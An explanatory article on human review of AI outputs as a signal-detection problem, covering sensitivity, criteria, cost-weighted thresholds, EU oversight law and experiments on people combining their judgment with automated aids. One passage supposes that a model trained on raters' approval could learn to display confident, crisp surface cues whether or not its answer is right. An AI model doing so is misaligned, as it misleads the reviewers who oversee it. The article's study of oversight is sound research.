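# How well human reviewers combine weak cues to catch flawed AI outputs

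## Reviewing AI outputs as a detection problem

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced, such as a diagnosis, a drafted letter, an image, code or an action proposed by a software agent, before anyone relies on it. The reviewer can accept, correct or reject the output. Hospitals, companies and public offices use such review as a safeguard, and AI developers use people's verdicts as training material. Reviewers seldom have proof that an output is wrong, so they must decide whether the available cues, some more reliable than others, together justify rejecting it. Psychologists have studied such decisions since the 1950s, mostly under the name of signal detection theory, which gives exact terms for what separates a good reviewer from a poor one.

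Radiology is a typical case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads CT scans of the head for acute haemorrhage, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability score, while a radiologist or emergency doctor makes the final decision. Suppose the tool reports no bleed on one scan and puts the probability of haemorrhage at 0.08, somewhat higher than it gives most clear scans. The radiologist notices a thin bright streak near the base of the skull. Fresh blood looks bright on CT, but bone in that region often produces similar streaks. The referral note mentions a fall and says that the patient takes blood thinners. None of these cues shows that the tool is wrong. Most people who fall while on blood thinners have no bleed, and if the score is well calibrated, 92 of every 100 scans with this score are clear. Even so, the radiologist may be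 right to overrule the tool.

An output is flawed if it is wrong, incomplete or harmful by a standard that someone could in principle check. A review has four possible outcomes. Rejecting a flawed output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Rejecting a sound output is a false alarm. Psychologists call accepting a sound output a correct rejection, because the observer in their experiments rejects the idea that a signal was present, but "correct acceptance" is clearer here. Prevalence is the share of reviewed outputs that are flawed.

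The streak, the score and the blood thinners are cues, which are observable features that make a flaw more or less likely but don't prove it or rule it out. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is actually associated with flaws. Cue salience is how readily it attracts attention. A cue can be high in one and low in the other. For example, a spelling mistake in a drafted scan report is easy to notice but is weak evidence about whether the diagnosis is correct. A slightly raised probability score in the corner of the screen is easier to miss, yet it may be the best evidence available.

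### Sensitivity and criterion

Engineers developed signal detection theory for electronic signals, and psychologists then adopted it to study how people hear faint tones or recognise faces. The theory treats all the evidence in a case as one quantity, which tends to be higher when the condition of interest is present. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure as evidence of glaucoma. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will therefore miss some diseased eyes and misdiagnose some healthy ones. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better evidence, with less overlap between the two groups.

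For most AI outputs there is no gauge to read. The evidence is the reviewer's own impression that something is off, which nobody else can observe, so researchers infer its properties from behaviour. They need two proportions: the hit rate H, which is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. From these come the two central measures of the theory:

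d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d' (read "d prime"), is sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence from flawed outputs and the average evidence from sound ones. When d' is zero, the reviewer cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones. The second measure, c, is the criterion, the position of the reviewer's cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the reviewer needs strong evidence to reject an output, and a negative c means weak evidence is enough. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) notes that some authors leave out the minus sign when calculating c, which reverses its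 meaning.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 10% are flawed, with a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. The reviewer rejects 70 of the 100 flawed outputs, misses the other 30, and wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 sound ones. These rates give a d' of 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.81, and a c of about 0.38, which indicates a mild reluctance to reject. The reviewer tells flawed from sound outputs fairly well. Shown one of each side by side, someone with this d' would pick out the flawed one about 90% of the time. Yet only 70 of the reviewer's 160 rejections, or 44%, are correct, so a colleague who saw only the rejections might well conclude that the reviewer rejects too readily.

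Plain accuracy is an even worse measure of this reviewer's performance. The reviewer decides correctly in 880 of 1,000 cases, or 88%, but someone who accepted every output without looking would score 90%.

Percent correct mixes the ability to see flaws with the willingness to act on them. This is a problem even when the items to be detected are common, as in an example from memory research in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Two people try to recognise faces they saw earlier, and half of the faces in the test are old. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Their accuracy is 84% and 74%, but both have a d' of about 2, which means they are about equally good at telling old faces from new ones. The second person is less accurate because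 they say "old" on much weaker evidence.

The same thing happens if the reviewer of the 1,000 outputs becomes stricter about rejecting them but is no better or worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. If the hit rate falls to 0.50 while d' stays at 1.81, the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to about 3.5% and c rises to 0.90. The reviewer now catches 50 flawed outputs instead of 70 and wrongly rejects about 32 sound ones instead of 90, so 50 of about 82 rejections are correct. Accuracy rises to nearly 92%, even though 20 more flawed outputs get through.

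### Where the criterion should lie

Whether that change was an improvement depends on what the errors cost. A reviewer who wants to keep total cost down should reject an output when the expected cost of accepting it is the greater one. Writing x for the evidence in the case, that means rejecting when

P(flawed given x) × cost of a miss > P(sound given x) × cost of a false alarm

Bayes' rule replaces each of these probabilities with a product: how common such outputs are, times how likely they are to produce evidence x. Rearranging gives a threshold for the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing x in a flawed output divided by the probability of seeing it in a sound one. The reviewer should reject when

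likelihood ratio > (P(sound) / P(flawed)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give a more general rule that assigns a value to each of the four outcomes. The version here sets the value of both kinds of correct decision to zero. They also show that the best criterion, c, is the threshold's natural logarithm divided by d'.

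With 10% of outputs flawed, the odds of a sound output are 9 to 1. If the two errors are equally bad, the reviewer should reject only on evidence that is at least nine times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors cancel and the threshold is 1. The table applies the rule to the reviewer with a d' of 1.81.

| Criterion (c) | Flawed outputs caught, of 100 | Sound outputs rejected, of 900 | Rejections that are right | Accuracy | This c is best if a miss costs |
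|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 165 | 82 of 247 | 81.7% | 9 times a false alarm |
| 0.38 | 70 | 90 | 70 of 160 | 88.0% | 4.5 times a false alarm |
| 0.90 | 50 | 32 | 50 of 82 | 91.8% | 1.8 times a false alarm |
| 1.22 | 38 | 15 | 38 of 53 | 92.2% | the same as a false alarm |

The bottom row shows the highest accuracy this reviewer can reach, and at that setting the reviewer misses 62 of 100 flawed outputs. An organisation that paid its reviewers by percent correct would reward this result. Maniscalco and colleagues make the general point that a criterion can be optimal only for a stated goal. This seems especially pertinent to AI review, where the person who sets the goal is often far removed from the person who suffers the consequences of a miss.

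Mammography shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Swets and colleagues describe two possible thresholds for calling a woman back after a mammogram, an estimated cancer probability of 0.05 or one of 0.02. In their illustration, the stricter threshold finds 80 of 100 cancers and calls back 20 of 100 healthy women, while the more lenient one finds 95 cancers and calls back 50 healthy women. The formula for d' gives 1.68 and 1.64, so accuracy is practically the same at both thresholds. Under the cost rule, acting at a probability of 0.05 makes sense if missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up, and acting at 0.02 makes sense if it is 49 times as bad. Few people who set such thresholds state this ratio. In 2000, Swets and colleagues found many demonstrations of better diagnostic accuracy but relatively few attempts to evaluate methods for choosing the threshold.

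### Noticing a cue and weighing it

The account so far assumes that the evidence has already been combined into a single quantity. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model covers the earlier stage. In this model, a judge cannot directly observe the thing in question, such as the presence of a bleed, and sees it only through a set of cues, as if through a lens. Each cue has a validity, meaning its true association with the state of the world, and some influence on the judgment. People judge well when the influence they give each cue matches its validity, and they can go wrong by giving a good cue too little influence or a poor one too much.

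A valid cue may lack influence for quite different reasons. The radiologist may never have seen the streak at the base of the skull, or may have seen it and put it down to bone. Gaube and colleagues, who build on both Brunswik and signal detection theory, separate these cases in their framework for human oversight of AI. In their account a reviewer gathers evidence by attending to cues, detecting them and interpreting them until there is enough to justify stepping in, and the process can fail at three points:

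- The cue may be unavailable. The system may log it somewhere the reviewer cannot look, show it too late or scatter it across several screens.
- The reviewer may fail to detect a cue that is on the screen, because of a poor layout, too little time, flagging attention or lack of training.
- The reviewer may detect the cue and misinterpret it, giving it the wrong weight or drawing the wrong conclusion about how likely and how serious the problem is.

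An alert or a cleaner layout helps a reviewer who overlooks a cue, but not one who sees it and misreads it. The second reviewer needs training, an explanation of why the cue is informative, or feedback on how earlier cases turned out. An experimenter can't tell which remedy is needed from hit and false-alarm rates alone, because overlooking a cue and underweighting it can lower d' by the same amount. To find out, the experimenter has to intervene, for instance by pointing out the cue and seeing whether the reviewer's decisions change.

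Gaube and colleagues also list the perceived costs of errors and interventions among the factors that shape interpretation. These costs affect the criterion rather than sensitivity, so their interpretation stage covers part of what c measures and part of what d' measures.

Salience causes errors at the detection stage. Swets and colleagues describe what radiologists call "satisfaction of search", in which a person who has noticed a few conspicuous features stops looking for the rest. They consider computers more persistent, since a program can prompt for every relevant feature in every case. They also say that statistical prediction rules weight evidence better, partly because the rules avoid counting the same information twice, an error unrelated to attention. Such a rule is fitted to past cases with known outcomes and weights each item of evidence by how much it adds to the others. Suppose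 that the CT tool gives a raised score and also highlights the region around the streak. A radiologist may treat these as two separate signs of a bleed, even if the score is raised because of that region. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and reviewers of AI outputs have many chances to make this mistake because a system's answer, confidence and explanation commonly have a single origin.

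### Applying the theory to oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for treating oversight of AI as signal detection. They assume that oversight reduces risk only if the people doing it reliably detect errors, meaning both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They separate two things that could go wrong, a person's sensitivity to errors and the person's response bias. Response bias, measured by c, is the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence. They sort the influences on both sensitivity and response bias into features of the task, the system and the person.

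Treating review as a detection problem helps match the remedy to the fault. Experience outside AI suggests that people easily get this wrong. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The decline usually comes from a change in response bias rather than from tired eyes, and a remedy for one cause would not fix the other. They also describe how radiologists in the 1940s were puzzled that colleagues read the same X-ray differently. Differing response biases turned out to be part of the explanation, and radiologists were then told to go through all images once with a lenient criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a strict criterion. Someone designing AI review could use the same procedure, but its value would depend on the second look bringing new evidence or at least fresh attention, because applying a stricter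 cut-off to the same impression is equivalent to using that cut-off from the start.

The approach is harder to apply when people disagree about what a flaw is. For a CT scan, a later scan or an operation can establish whether there was a bleed. Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, but accept that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose that an AI tool shortlists 30 of 100 male applicants and 21 of 100 female applicants. The four-fifths rule, a common yardstick in the United States, compares groups' selection rates and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign; here the ratio is 0.7. A reviewer who takes equal rates as the standard will reject the shortlist. A reviewer who asks whether equally qualified applicants had equal chances may accept it, or may reject another shortlist in which the rates are identical. The same rejection can be a hit by the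 first standard and a false alarm by the second, so neither reviewer's d' can be calculated until someone chooses between the standards. The four-fifths rule does not settle that choice. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it is a crude test which will often flag the wrong practices and miss others that deserve scrutiny.

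Experimental evidence suggests that disagreement over standards can look like a difference in caution. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) reports a series of studies in which people judged whether decisions were discriminatory. The amount of harm done had a small effect on sensitivity and a large effect on response bias, and one study traced the shift in bias to the observers' views of what a fair standard would be. In tasks like these, a low c may therefore reflect either excessive caution or a more demanding idea of fairness, and telling a reviewer to be less cautious would not address the second.

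Even with an agreed standard, someone has to find out which outputs were flawed. Swets and colleagues rank fields by how well they can determine the truth, placing medicine fairly high and lie detection low, since courts make mistakes and confessions can be false. They also warn that the system under test should have no part in determining the truth, which is quite relevant to AI review. If a hospital's final diagnosis relies on the CT tool's report, a radiologist who wrongly deferred to the tool will appear to have been right.

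Sensitivity and criterion can be cleanly separated only if the evidence from flawed outputs and the evidence from sound ones follow normal distributions of equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. They note that testing it requires graded ratings, such as how sure reviewers are that an output is flawed, rather than simple accept-or-reject decisions. There is some reason to doubt the assumption for AI outputs, because flaws range from glaring to nearly invisible, while sound outputs may look much alike.

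Estimates of d' are also less reliable when there are few cases. A hit rate of exactly 1 or a false-alarm rate of exactly 0 has no finite z, so researchers usually replace it with a value half a case short of the extreme. A reviewer who catches all of 25 flawed outputs gets an adjusted hit rate of 0.98 (24.5/25), while one who catches all of 5 gets 0.90 (4.5/5). If their false-alarm rates are equal, their d' values differ by about 0.8, even though neither missed a flawed output. Where flaws are rare, a study needs many outputs, or deliberately planted errors, to measure reliably how well reviewers detect them.

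### Why it matters how well people do this

Developers of AI models have people compare or rate outputs, then adjust the model towards what the raters preferred. A miss at this stage lets one bad output through and also rewards the model for producing it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error in supervision as a research problem, with sources including limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning. The institute assumes that an output's quality can be known in principle, even if the rater cannot discern it immediately, and that the model knows more about the task than the rater does. Its example is code whose behaviour people cannot predict from reading it.

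Raters in that position have to rely on cues. The institute observes that people can judge how far to trust a human expert from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, without being experts themselves, and it asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. These cues are highly salient, and people have learned their validity from experience with other people. It is an open question whether they have any validity when the author is a language model, and a model trained on raters' approval could learn to produce them whether or not its answer is right.

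The law also depends on reviewers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of certain products and systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, the Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites a European Commission assessment that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that deploy them must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Langer, Lazar and Baum write that overseers should be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its outputs correctly, override them and stop the system.

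Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Laux and Ruschemeier find this odd for three reasons. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are surely subject to others. The provider must enable awareness, but the bias occurs in the deploying organisation, where workload and incentives help to produce it. And a breach would be hard to prove, because many decisions again lack a standard for what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

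Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate or maximum false-alarm rate for overseers. An organisation could appoint competent overseers and give them a stop button without knowing their d'. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, considers that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. It attributes this in many cases to poor implementation or to the person's lack of control over the system.

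## People combining their own evidence with an automated aid's signal

A radiologist who reads a scan and then looks at an automated aid's probability score has two sources of evidence on the same question. Using both should allow better decisions than using either alone. Signal detection theory predicts how much better, so experimenters can measure how much of the possible gain people get. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured this using a simple perceptual task and a simulated aid of known quality. Their participants made better decisions with the aid than without it, but would have done better still by copying its answer every time.

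### Weighting by reliability

When two imperfect measurements disagree, the best estimate is an average that weights each by its reliability, defined as one divided by the variance of its errors. If the error variances are 1 and 4, the reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, and the ideal weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted average then has an error variance of 0.8, lower than that of the better measurement. Even a poor second measurement helps a little if its errors are independent of the first one's and it gets a suitably small weight.

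Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. Four observers judged the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall, which they saw through stereo glasses and felt between finger and thumb using force-feedback devices. The experimenters made sight less reliable by adding random noise to the picture. They first measured each sense alone. Observers could detect a height difference of about 8.5% by touch. By sight, the threshold ranged from 4% with a clear picture to 20% with the noisiest one. These thresholds imply that sight should get about 82% of the weight when the picture is clear, but only about 15% when it is noisiest.

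The experimenters then let observers use both senses, and on some trials made the two disagree slightly, which no observer noticed. Suppose a ridge looked 58 mm tall and felt 52 mm tall. If it seemed equal in height to an ordinary ridge of 57 mm, the observer had given sight five-sixths of the weight. Without feedback, observers shifted their weights with the noise much as the theory predicted, and their precision with both senses was close to the predicted best. The noise level changed at random between trials, so they must have set the weights within the one second that each ridge was present.

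The same logic gives a rule for accept-or-reject decisions. Let each source supply one number, x, with a spread of 1 and an average of +d'/2 for flawed outputs and −d'/2 for sound ones. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for that number is then d' × x. If the sources are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply and the logarithms add, so the ideal combined evidence is

d'₁x₁ + d'₂x₂

Each source's ideal weight is therefore its own d'. The average of this sum differs between flawed and sound outputs by d'₁² + d'₂². Its variance is also d'₁² + d'₂², and dividing the difference by the square root of the variance gives

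d' combined = √(d'₁² + d'₂²)

For a person with a d' of 1.5 and an aid with a d' of 2.0, the ideal combination has a d' of 2.5. If flawed and sound outputs are equally common and judgments aren't biased toward either answer, the person alone is right 77% of the time, the aid 84% and the ideal combination 89%. The exact weights matter little, since equal weights would give a d' of 2.47 and lower accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point. Whether their errors are independent matters more, because combining them helps less when the person and the aid tend to make the same mistakes.

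### When the aid gives only a verdict

Many aids only sound an alarm or stay silent, without showing their evidence, so a case that barely crossed the aid's threshold looks the same as an obvious one. In the mid-1980s Robert Sorkin and his co-authors worked out how a person should use such a signal. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, considered operators in automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms, and treated the person and the alarm as a single detection system with partly overlapping information. Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that a different threshold works better for the alarm and the person together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can bring large gains.

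In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin published the contingent criterion model, which remains the usual account of how people use yes-or-no aids. The person sees the aid's signal first and adjusts their own cut-off in response. They should accept weaker evidence of a fault after an alarm and require stronger evidence after an all-clear.

The worked example shows how large the shift should be. The aid with a d' of 2.0 is right 84% of the time, so once it has flagged an output as flawed the odds are about 5.3 to 1 that it is correct. The person should overrule it only if their own evidence is more than 5.3 times as likely to come from a sound output as from a flawed one. In terms of the criterion, c should fall by ln(5.3)/1.5, or about 1.11, after a flag and rise by the same amount after an all-clear. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later study of aided detection,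 gives the resulting hit rate as a mixture of two kinds of case:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c₊) × H(aid) + Φ(d'/2 − c₋) × (1 − H(aid))

Here d' is the person's own sensitivity, c₊ and c₋ are the person's cut-offs after a flag and after an all-clear, and H(aid) is the aid's hit rate. Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The combined d' is about 2.3 and accuracy is about 87%, compared with 89% if the person could see the aid's evidence.

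The ideal strategy requires people to defer to the aid more than they may find comfortable. If the person and the aid judged separately, they would disagree in 31% of cases, and the person would be right in only 39% of those. Under the ideal strategy, the person would overrule the aid in the roughly 8% of cases where their contrary evidence is strongest, and would be right about two-thirds of the time when doing so.

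Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best result that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together over a range of abilities. Two equal partners with a d' of 1 can reach about 1.3. A person with a d' of 1 who joins an aid with a d' of 2 can raise the total only to about 2.06, a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy. The person can easily lose that much by trusting the aid too little, and a good observer who trusts a poor aid too much will do worse than without it. When the two differ a lot in ability, the combination beats its better member only if the person's trust in the aid falls within a small range. An organisation that adds a weak reviewer to a strong automated check therefore has little to gain in detection from the reviewer's judgments.

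### The dot experiments

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments at Flinders University with 113 participants in total. Participants looked at squares of blue and orange dots and had to identify the more common colour, which made up 52% of the dots on average. In the cover story, they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral. After practice, each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid, and learned after every image whether their answer was correct.

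The computer generated each of the aid's verdicts from a random number, without analysing the image. It drew the number from one of two normal distributions, depending on the correct answer. This gave the aid a d' of exactly 3, an accuracy of 93% and errors unrelated to the participants' own. The instructions stated the aid's accuracy. Participants saw the verdict just before each image. In the first and third experiments, it came with a strength rating, such as "Orange 2.14", and the instructions explained that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be correct. In the second, participants saw only the colour.

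The researchers used each person's unaided results to predict their performance with the aid under seven strategies. The table's third column applies each strategy to the person with a d' of 1.5 and the aid with a d' of 2.0. The last column shows how far the predictions exceeded the participants' actual d', averaged over the three experiments.

| Strategy | How the person uses the aid | d' in the worked example | Predicted minus actual d' |
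|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sources' graded evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sources' graded evidence with equal weights | 2.47 | 0.92 |
| Ideal contingent criterion | Moves own cut-off by the ideal amount after each verdict | 2.27 | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no" only if person and aid both reach "no" | 2.19 | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the more sensitive of the two | 2.00 | 0.29 |
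| Probability matching | Settles disagreements at random, siding with the aid as often as it is right overall | 1.91 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements by an even chance | 1.74 | −0.27 |

Participants' sensitivity was closest to that predicted by probability matching, the second-worst strategy. They were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, while the aid alone was right 93% of the time. The aid's accuracy was in practice the "best decides" benchmark, since the aid was more accurate than nearly every participant. Participants could have matched it without any statistics by never overruling the aid.

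Bartlett and McCarley concluded that people probably were not following the matching strategy, even though their sensitivity matched what it predicts. Siding with the aid in 93% of disagreements, as the strategy requires, would produce extreme cut-offs, but the participants' cut-offs were much more moderate. Two other explanations fitted the data about equally well. In one, people settle disagreements at random, each with their own fixed rate of deferring to the aid. In the other, people follow the contingent criterion model but don't move the cut-off far enough. The estimated cut-off was −0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, while the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19.

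Bartlett and McCarley tentatively favour the second explanation. The first fits only if people's deferral rates are spread evenly from never to always, with no common tendency. The second agrees with many earlier findings that people adjust their cut-offs too little when the frequency of signals or the consequences of errors change, a pattern known as "sluggish beta". The difference matters for AI review because a reviewer who defers at random overrules the aid as readily on a faint hunch as on strong evidence, while one with a sluggish cut-off overrules it too often but does so in the cases where their own evidence is strongest.

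Sluggishness may not fully explain the observed accuracy. A person with an unaided d' of 2 and the estimated cut-offs would be right about 92% of the time, somewhat above the observed 90%. Accuracy would fall further if cut-offs varied between people or drifted from trial to trial, or if people looked less carefully at the image once they knew the aid's answer.

Related experiments found the same shortfall with more realistic material. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated it in a security task, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reported results closest to the least efficient strategies it tested.

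People also appear to fall further short of the best use of an aid as the aid improves. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task among 127 people. Performance fell short of the ideal in every condition, and the gap was widest with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task. Adjusting too little for the aid's reliability when deciding whether to overrule it would produce this pattern. If an aid is right 60% of the time, a person should overrule it when their own evidence favours the other answer by more than 1.5 to 1. The threshold rises to about 13 to 1 for an aid that is right 93% of the time, and to 99 to 1 at 99%. Someone who always requires odds of about 4 to 1 will therefore defer too much to the 60% aid and far too little to the 99% aid.

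### Why advice is harder to use than touch

The observers in Ernst and Banks's experiment weighted sight and touch almost perfectly within a second and without being taught. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did much worse, despite having a stated error rate, unlimited viewing time and feedback on every trial. One likely reason is that a sense carries information about its own reliability. Ernst and Banks suggest a mechanism in which some nerve cells respond most to particular heights. A clear view produces a sharp peak of activity across these cells, while a noisy view produces a broad, low one. Multiplying the activity from sight by the activity from touch gives a peak close to the sharper of the two, so the brain could weight by reliability without calculating a variance.

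A display such as "Orange 2.14" looks equally clear whether the aid is right or wrong, so people must learn how much to trust it, which was not easy in this experiment. A rating of 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the verdict was correct, while a rating of 0.3 meant odds of about 2.5 to 1. The instructions didn't explain how to convert ratings to odds. To work this out, participants would have had to notice which ratings went with the aid's errors, and an aid that is right 93% of the time makes only about seven errors in 100 trials. Bartlett and McCarley add that ideal weighting requires people to know how variable their own impressions are and how their sensitivity compares with the aid's.

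The arithmetic alone can't explain the result, because a simple rule would have worked well. Bartlett and McCarley suggest following the aid when its rating is high and judging the image oneself otherwise. With a cut-off of 0.5, participants would have judged only about 14% of the images themselves, but those images included two-thirds of the aid's errors. A person with 84% accuracy who used this rule would have been right about 95% of the time. The researchers suspect that participants ignored the ratings to save effort.

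An aid may also draw attention away from the raw evidence. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1974 experiment in which people listened for a faint sound while a light indicated when it was likely. They mostly gave the light too little weight. When the light was highly valid, however, they seemed to listen less, even though the sound alone was still the better source. Two senses that explore the same object don't compete in quite this way. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that the near-ideal results for sight and touch came from stimuli that coincided in space. An aid's verdict in a corner of the screen, by contrast, has to be read separately and then related to the image.

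Worse performance after a wrong cue does not by itself show that the cue stopped people from searching properly. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, observers' d' was highest when the computer's cue was correct, lower with no cue and lowest when the cue was wrong. An ideal observer would show the same ordering, because anyone who gives weight to a cue does worse when it is wrong. In the worked example, the ideal person catches 77% of flawed outputs when working alone, but only 36% of those the aid has passed. Showing that attention has shifted requires a more direct measure, such as where people look, or a comparison with what ideal weighting would predict for the same cases.

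### Is perception really optimal?

The contrast between how people combine sight and touch and how they use advice would be weaker if perception were worse than it is usually thought to be. In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev and Denison (2018) argue that psychologists have overstated how good perception is. They review eight kinds of suboptimal performance, including poorly placed cut-offs, confidence ratings that don't fit the evidence and wrong weights in cue combination.

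Averages can also hide individual errors. In one reanalysed data set, 17 people judged whether striped patterns tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, in four sessions each. People in such tasks usually look close to unbiased as a group, but in 57 of the 68 sessions the individual leaned significantly towards one answer, and people tended to keep the same leaning from one day to the next. Claims of optimal behaviour therefore call for caution when they depend on group averages or, as in Ernst and Banks's study, on four observers.

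Rahnev and Denison argue that "optimal" has no meaning until someone specifies the noise in the senses, the person's beliefs about how common each stimulus is, how bad each kind of error is and the rule for deciding. A person who looks biased may be applying the best rule but weighing the errors differently. For instance, some people may treat a false alarm as worse than a miss because reporting something that wasn't there feels like lying. Rahnev and Denison do not conclude that people are bad at perception. They want researchers to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and to build models that explain it across many tasks.

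The published replies defend optimality as a research tool. Stocker (2019), in *Credo for optimality*, accepts that the distinction between optimal and suboptimal is of little use for comparing models, but points out that the assumption of optimality produced many of those models. He would keep the assumption and add the brain's known limits as constraints. Simen and Balcı (2018) agree with much of the criticism, but maintain that one version of the assumption, that people maximise their rate of reward, has been a useful hypothesis.

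The dispute over whether perception is optimal matters little to the question of how well people use an aid. Bartlett and McCarley use the ideal observer as a benchmark rather than a theory of the mind, and they compare it with several explicit alternatives, which is close to what Rahnev and Denison recommend. Bartlett and McCarley's most telling result, that participants did worse than the aid alone, holds however one defines optimal perception. The dispute does weaken the assumption that people would combine evidence perfectly if a designer could make an aid's output feel like input from one of their senses.

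### Attempts to improve combination

Showing people how sure the aid is made no detectable difference in the dot experiments, although in theory it gives them information that a verdict alone leaves out. The aid raised d' by 0.48 with strength ratings and by 0.55 without them. Earlier research is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley cite several studies in which graded alarms led to better decisions than yes-or-no alarms, and others that found no such benefit. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, the two researchers also tested different ways of displaying the aid's cues and found no effect on how much people depended on the aid.

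A graded signal may even make reviewers' decisions worse. In Zhou (2026), *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, graduate students searched baggage images for weapons and other forbidden items, with aids that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. One version of the aid displayed only "Danger" or "Safe", and the other added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. With the 90% aid, the students' d' was significantly lower with four messages than with two. It averaged 1.87 with four messages, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. Yet the four messages gave the students all the information that the two did and more. "Danger" was correct in 24 of 27 cases in the four-message version and in 27 of 34 in the two-message version.

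Only six people used each level of reliability, so this result should be repeated before designers rely on it. With the two-message version, the students did better than the aid at every level. Their d' was about 70% higher than the aid's with the weakest aid and 11% higher with the strongest. These results aren't directly comparable with the dot experiments, which they seem to contradict, because Zhou did not measure how well the students did without an aid, so the size of the ideal gain is unknown. The analysis also left out one participant for being less accurate than the aid, a failure that Bartlett and McCarley found to be typical.

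Feedback and incentives have helped little so far. All of Bartlett and McCarley's participants learned after each image whether they were right, which many reviewers of AI outputs never find out. In the third experiment, they also won or lost five points per image and saw a running total. The aid's benefit was 0.58, compared with 0.48 in the otherwise similar first experiment, a difference well within the range of chance. The points had no cash value, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger incentives or another kind of feedback might work. Feedback on single decisions may also be the wrong kind, because it doesn't show people how often they were right when they overruled the aid, which they would need to know to correct their cut-off.

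Participants had 50 practice trials with the aid before the experiment, but this did not solve the problem either. Bartlett and McCarley propose studying explicit instruction, which could teach people how much weight to give a particular rating. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* examines general expertise in the task instead. Certified screeners had a d' of 2.31 and novices 1.32, and the aid significantly improved detection only for the novices. The screeners may have ignored good advice, but an aid much weaker than they were would have produced the same result. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations imply that ignoring such an aid barely reduces performance.

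Another approach is to give the person fewer chances to overrule the aid. Zhou included a mode that dimmed and hid the images the aid considered safe, leaving the students to check only the flagged ones. Students with the 70% aid disliked this mode because the aid missed three in ten forbidden items and they had no chance to find them. Students with the 90% aid gave it the highest trust ratings of the three versions, although most of the differences in trust were not statistically significant. Even the 90% aid would have missed one in ten forbidden items, and the person can't catch those misses in this mode, so the mode's value depends on how bad a miss is.

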